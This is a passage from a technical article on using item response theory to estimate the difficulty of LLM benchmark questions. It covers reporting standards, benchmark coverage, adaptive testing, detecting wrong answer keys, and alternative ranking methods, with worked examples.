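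Another option is to use models as the link instead of items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) divides large benchmarks into as many as 50 parts and calibrates each separately. The parts share a scale because the same 3,467 to 4,680 models answered every item. Saved models keep the same abilities, so researchers can run them on new questions years later. This avoids the problem of anchor items leaking into training data. However, old models become less useful as questions get harder, because they fail nearly all the hard ones.

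### What a published difficulty score should state

A user can apply these corrections only if the publisher explains where the score came from. The invented example below shows the minimum information the publisher needs to give.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Pool | 120 models from 31 combinations of base model and size |
| Date | Answers from March 2026, newest model from February 2026 |
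| Prompt and scoring | Lettered options, up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning, no tools, one run |
| IRT model | 1PL fitted by marginal maximum likelihood, average ability set to 0 |
| Difficulty and uncertainty | 1.2 logits, standard error 0.25 |
| Test outside the pool | Ten models from two excluded families, standard deviation of misfit 0.9 logits |

The number of combinations matters because a list of models can contain many near-copies. Users can tell from the date which generations of models the score describes and how long the question has been available for training. The fitting method should be listed with the IRT model because Jiang and colleagues found that some popular methods give unreliable item parameters when the pool is small.

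A benchmark's name doesn't specify the exact prompt a model received. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends recording the original item separately from the text the model received, along with the model's settings and response. Its OpenEval collection does this for more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, with 11 to 252 models per dataset. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) is a similar shared collection, and one of its case studies fits IRT models to the recorded right and wrong answers. If publishers release the response matrix as well as the difficulty scores, users can recalibrate the scores on the models most similar to their own.

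Tests on models outside the pool should hold out whole families or the newest models, and report errors on individual items as well as average accuracy. The standard deviation of the misfit is especially useful because users need it to calculate the combined estimate, which depends on how far eight runs of their own model should move the published score.

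## What difficulty scores are used for and how their errors carry through

The harm done by a wrong difficulty score depends on how the score is used. Researchers who sort training questions into easy and hard groups can tolerate a few misplaced questions. Errors matter more when a use depends on the exact distances between scores, or on the scores of a few dozen questions.

### Describing a benchmark's spread of difficulty

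Sun and colleagues used difficulty scores to check how evenly 25 benchmarks cover the range from easy to hard. They calibrated 21 of the benchmarks on 12 open models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. Each model attempted every item 32 times on four small sets of contest problems, and four or eight times on the rest of the 21. For the other four benchmarks, which test agents, they used HAL's results, with one run per agent.

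They rescaled each benchmark's difficulties so that the easiest item is at 0 and the hardest at 1, then calculated two measures. The *mismatch* is the average distance the items would have to move along this scale to match a target distribution. Without a particular purpose in mind, Sun and colleagues use an even spread as the target. For n items sorted from easiest to hardest, with rescaled difficulties zᵢ, the formula is:

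mismatch = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ − (i − ½)/n|

The other measure is the *largest gap*, the widest stretch of the scale that contains no item. The next table shows both measures for two invented benchmarks of five items each, which differ only in their hardest item.

| Difficulties in logits | After rescaling | Mismatch | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
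| −2, −1, 0, 1, 6 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 1 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

One extremely hard item triples the mismatch because it squeezes all the others into the lower part of the scale. If no model solved that item, the prior largely determines the top of the scale.

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10. The highest was 0.178, for the school science questions in ScienceQA, and the lowest was 0.036, for the agent benchmark CORE-Bench Hard. The count of ten is sensitive to estimation error, which gives each mismatch a standard deviation of about 0.011. One set of logic puzzles fell just below the cut-off, at 0.099.

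Sun and colleagues prove that the size of the mismatch limits how far a benchmark can distort a comparison between two models. If one model's lead over another changes by at most five percentage points per tenth of the scale, a mismatch of 0.10 can change the overall lead by at most five points. They also prove that an even spread is the safest target for someone who doesn't know where on the scale two models differ.

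Both proofs take the scale as given, but the choice of scale is partly arbitrary. Replacing each difficulty with its percentile within the benchmark would keep the items in the same order but space them evenly, so every benchmark's mismatch would be about zero. A mismatch of 0.10 must therefore be interpreted relative to the logit scale, the prior, and the easiest and hardest items.

Eight benchmarks had a largest gap of at least 0.10. Three are AIME exams of 30 problems each, with largest gaps from 0.119 to 0.179. Thirty difficulties scattered at random would leave a largest gap of about 0.13 on average, so these values are unremarkable. Sun and colleagues reply that a gap is a real limitation whatever its cause. If a model improves only on difficulties inside the gap, the benchmark can't detect the improvement, however many times the model takes the test.

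However, the 1PL used to estimate the difficulties rules out such an improvement, because it assumes that a rise in ability raises the chance of success on every item, including those on either side of the gap. An item whose difficulty is half a logit from a model's ability is also 94% as informative as one whose difficulty matches it exactly. Gaps matter most for models that don't follow the 1PL, but the items' estimated difficulties are also in doubt for those models.

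To fill the gaps, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions until their difficulty was close to the middle of a gap. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The new questions' estimated difficulties were within 0.005 of their targets on average, but the estimates came from the same 12 models. In the earlier example of 12 models that differ on an item, the standard error was at least 0.35 logits, or about 0.06 on a scale that covers six logits. Many of the new questions could therefore fall outside the gaps for a different model.

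Removing questions from overcrowded parts of the difficulty scale can bring a benchmark's ranking of models closer to the ranking from other benchmarks. Sun and colleagues trimmed each of eight maths benchmarks to spread its questions more evenly by difficulty, then compared its ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, compared with 0.895 after random trimming. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790.

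Misfit affects a benchmark's overall distribution of difficulty less than it affects individual items. Suppose the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits, and a target model's misfits are independent of them, with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The difficulties for that model then have a standard deviation of 2.24 logits, which is only 12% larger, even though many items change rank. A claim that a benchmark is mostly easy is therefore more reliable than a list of its hardest questions.

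### Choosing the next question for each model

In adaptive testing, a program chooses each question according to the model's answers so far. Fluid Benchmarking, the method that Hofmann and colleagues developed, holds the 2PL item parameters from the pool fixed. After each answer, it re-estimates the target's ability and selects the unused item with the most *Fisher information*, a measure of how much an answer would narrow down that ability:

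I = a² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance of success at the current ability estimate. The next table shows the information from three items when that estimate is 1.

| Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 2% | 0.07 |

Every test begins with the same question, and later questions get harder or easier depending on the answers. The program tends to choose questions that sharply separate stronger from weaker test-takers and that the target has about an even chance of solving.

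Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on 61 to 94 versions of each of their six models, saved at intervals during initial training. The next table compares the method with simpler ones when each version answers only 50 items per benchmark, and also shows how it compares with accuracy on the full benchmarks.

| Method | Rank distance | Fluctuation | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 15.2 | 19.1 | 0.62 |
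| 2PL ability from random items | 11.1 | 15.7 | 0.69 |
| 2PL ability from chosen items | 8.8 | 6.5 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy on all items | 9.1 | 23.8 | 0.85 |

Rank distance is the gap between a version's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests the same skill, so lower is better. Fluctuation measures how much the results jump between neighbouring versions, relative to the total improvement. The last column is the rank correlation between training progress and measured performance. Estimating ability with the 2PL accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance, and choosing the items accounts for most of the fall in fluctuation.

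Selecting for high discrimination also makes the test less likely to include faulty questions. On MMLU, a random sample of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive test.

The six test models resembled the pool. If a model doesn't resemble the pool, some of the chosen items may be unexpectedly easy for it and others unexpectedly hard, in which case the errors in its estimated ability tend to cancel. But if every chosen item is one logit easier for the model than for the pool, the test overestimates its ability by one logit, just as shifted anchor items do.

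Hofmann and colleagues suggest stopping the test once the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough, which took about 20 items early in one model's training and more than 80 midway. That standard error is calculated as if the item parameters were right for the model being tested. If they are wrong, the test would still stop once the standard error was small enough, but with the wrong ability estimate.

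Fitting several benchmarks on one scale can also hide a model's real behaviour on one of them, which is one reason for giving each benchmark its own scale. The model Amber-6.7B gets worse at TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, as its training proceeds. When Hofmann and colleagues put all six benchmarks on one scale, the model's estimated ability rose instead. The fit gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend, which hid the decline.

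When the target model is stronger than every model in the pool, the adaptive test soon reaches the items that no pool model solved. These items are all tied in difficulty, so the test has no basis for choosing between them. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the item parameters need regular updates with results from newer models.

### Telling a wrong answer key from a hard question

When the answer key is wrong, the success rate usually falls as ability rises, as it did for the earlier item that only the two weakest testers solved. A hard question with a correct key has a low success rate for most models, but the rate rises among the strongest.

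Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this difference into a test. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some items are multiple-choice questions, and others ask which of several responses to a request is best. After estimating the models' abilities, they fitted two versions of the 4PL to each item, one with a ceiling of 1, so that its curve can only rise with ability, and one with a ceiling of 0, so that its curve can only fall. Their indicator is the average log-likelihood per answer under the falling curve minus that under the rising curve, and a positive value suggests that the item's key is wrong.

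The next table applies the test to three invented questions with four options, each answered by ten weak, ten average and ten strong models.

| Question | Weak models matching the key | Average | Strong | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, correct key | 2 | 2 | 6 | −0.08 |
| Wrong key | 4 | 2 | 0 | +0.11 |
| Hard, correct key, tempting wrong option | 3 | 2 | 0 | +0.08 |

The indicator separates the first two questions but not the last two. If weak models guess and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong option, the pattern looks like the one a wrong answer key produces. Land and Bikel found six possible cases among 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. They assumed all the GPQA keys were correct and counted these six as false alarms.

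For the other benchmarks, GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer key was right after reading other models' arguments for and against it. Among the 200 items with the highest indicator values, 95% had a wrong key, excluding those GPT-5.4 considered a matter of opinion. The indicator was positive for 874 items, of which 81% had a wrong key or were a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest.

Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key is much simpler and did nearly as well. Of the top 200 items in that ranking, 91.5% had wrong keys, compared with 72.5% when items were ranked by low 2PL discrimination. The figures also depend on GPT-5.4 being right where other strong models disagree with a key, and it may share their mistakes. As a partial check, Land and Bikel reviewed by hand every non-GPQA item with an indicator above 0.05.

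Some of the errors are obvious. In one GSM8K problem, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is 240, but the answer key lists 150, and a multiple-choice version of the benchmark has the same error and doesn't include 240 as an option. Other errors come from how researchers built a benchmark. In the hard chat section of RM-Bench, the "better" response is a shortened one, often a single sentence, and the "worse" one is detailed but contains a planted mistake. The indicator was positive for 32% of these items because strong models often preferred the detailed response.

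Finding wrong answer keys requires a varied pool of models. Among the 100 items with the highest indicators, the share with wrong keys fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. The test also relies on a single overall ability for each model. If the strongest models overall are weak on a particular topic, as GPT-5 was on communication skills in the medical benchmark, they may fail questions there that weaker models solve, which would make those questions look mislabelled. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for people to review and don't change any keys automatically.

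Once reviewers have confirmed that a key is wrong, misfit on that item can help show whether a model has learned the benchmark's labels. A model that is good at the task should be less likely to match a wrong key, so one that matches many of them may have learned the labels. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score other models' responses, matched 78% of the keys that the indicator flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data came from public collections that may overlap with the benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't check for overlap, and the model might instead have learned the same labelling habits.

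### Giving more credit for hard questions

Some rankings give models more credit for solving hard questions. The 1PL can't produce such a ranking from a complete response matrix, because two models with the same number of correct answers always get the same ability estimate. The 2PL gives more weight to questions with high discrimination, which aren't necessarily the hard ones.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, proposed a method without a fitted curve, based on the PageRank algorithm for ranking web pages. Each question divides its difficulty score equally among the models that solved it, and each model divides its competency score equally among the questions it failed:

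competency of a model = Σ (difficulty of each solved question / number of models that solved it)

difficulty of a question = Σ (competency of each failing model / number of questions that model failed)

A program repeats the two calculations until the scores settle. It also adds a small equal share for every model and question, which guarantees a single solution. This took about 6 milliseconds on 30 models and 35,550 questions from six benchmarks.

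In the invented matrix of testers A to D, everyone solved item 1, so EIP leaves it out. These are the results for the other items without the equal shares.

| | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers who failed | C, D | B, D | A, C, D |
| Failure rate | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of total difficulty | 12% | 47% | 41% |

Item 3 gets the highest difficulty score, although more testers failed item 4. Tester B failed only item 3, so all of B's competency goes to that item. B also scores well above A (47% of the total against 29%), though both solved three of the four items. If B failed item 3 through bad luck or an unusual weakness, that one answer has distorted the item scores and the tester scores.

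With thousands of questions, no single answer matters this much, but the failures of strong models still affect difficulty scores the most. A model with 90% accuracy on 35,550 questions fails 3,555 of them, while one with 30% accuracy fails 24,885. Each failure by the stronger model therefore receives a seven times larger share of that model's competency score, which is usually higher too. If several leading models unexpectedly fail the same question, it can look much harder than it is for the other models.

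EIP ranks the models in mostly the same order as accuracy does, with a Kendall's τ of 0.85. The differences are mainly between models with neighbouring ranks, whose order can also be reversed by removing items that favour particular model families. In one larger change, EIP ranked Qwen2-0.5B, with an accuracy of 20.2%, above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, with 30.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2 solving 5.5% of the hard questions while DeepSeek solved only 2.4%. But many of the questions are multiple-choice, and EIP makes no allowance for guessing. Guessing would get about 10% of MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions right, so Qwen2's extra credit for hard questions may reflect luck.

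To check the difficulty scores, 20 people judged which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. EIP agreed with their consensus on 90% of the pairs, compared with 62.9% for a simple count of failures and 50% for the 1PL. The last two figures should be nearly the same, because the 1PL and the failure count rank questions identically on a complete matrix. The difference must come from an imprecise fit or the handling of ties, so the comparison is weak evidence about IRT.

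A simulation with five invented models is also weak support, because it shows only that EIP follows the rule built into the simulation. Zhang and colleagues gave two models 85 correct answers each. One had one more hard question right and one fewer medium-difficulty question right, and they defined it as better. EIP ranked that model first, while the 1PL tied the two. Whether getting a hard question right should make up for missing an easier one depends on what the ranking is for.

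The mix of model sizes in the pool strongly affected the difficulty scores. With only large models, EIP classed 58% of the questions as too easy. With only small or only medium-sized models, it classed more than 30% as impossible. Mixing the sizes reduced these extremes to below 3%. When Zhang and colleagues removed a random half of the 30 models, the new difficulties still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the originals, but a random half has about the same mix of sizes, so this did not test the effect of changing the mix.

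### Treating whole benchmarks as items

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) fits the logistic curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model's score on a benchmark, such as 70%, replaces the usual 0 or 1. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has one ability. This puts models that took different benchmarks on one scale, if other models' results link those benchmarks.

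Misfits on single questions matter less here because many of them cancel within a benchmark, but those that affect a whole benchmark remain. Suppose a model's ability is estimated from four equally informative benchmarks, and its developer trained it on tasks much like those in one of them. If this training makes that benchmark two logits easier for the model, its estimated ability rises by about half a logit.

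Wrong answer keys also distort the top of the scale. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's keys are wrong, so a perfect model would score 90%. Two other models score 85% and 89%. A logistic curve with a slope of 1 and an upper limit of 100% places them 0.36 logits apart. On the questions with correct keys, they score 94.4% and 98.9%, a difference of 1.66 logits.
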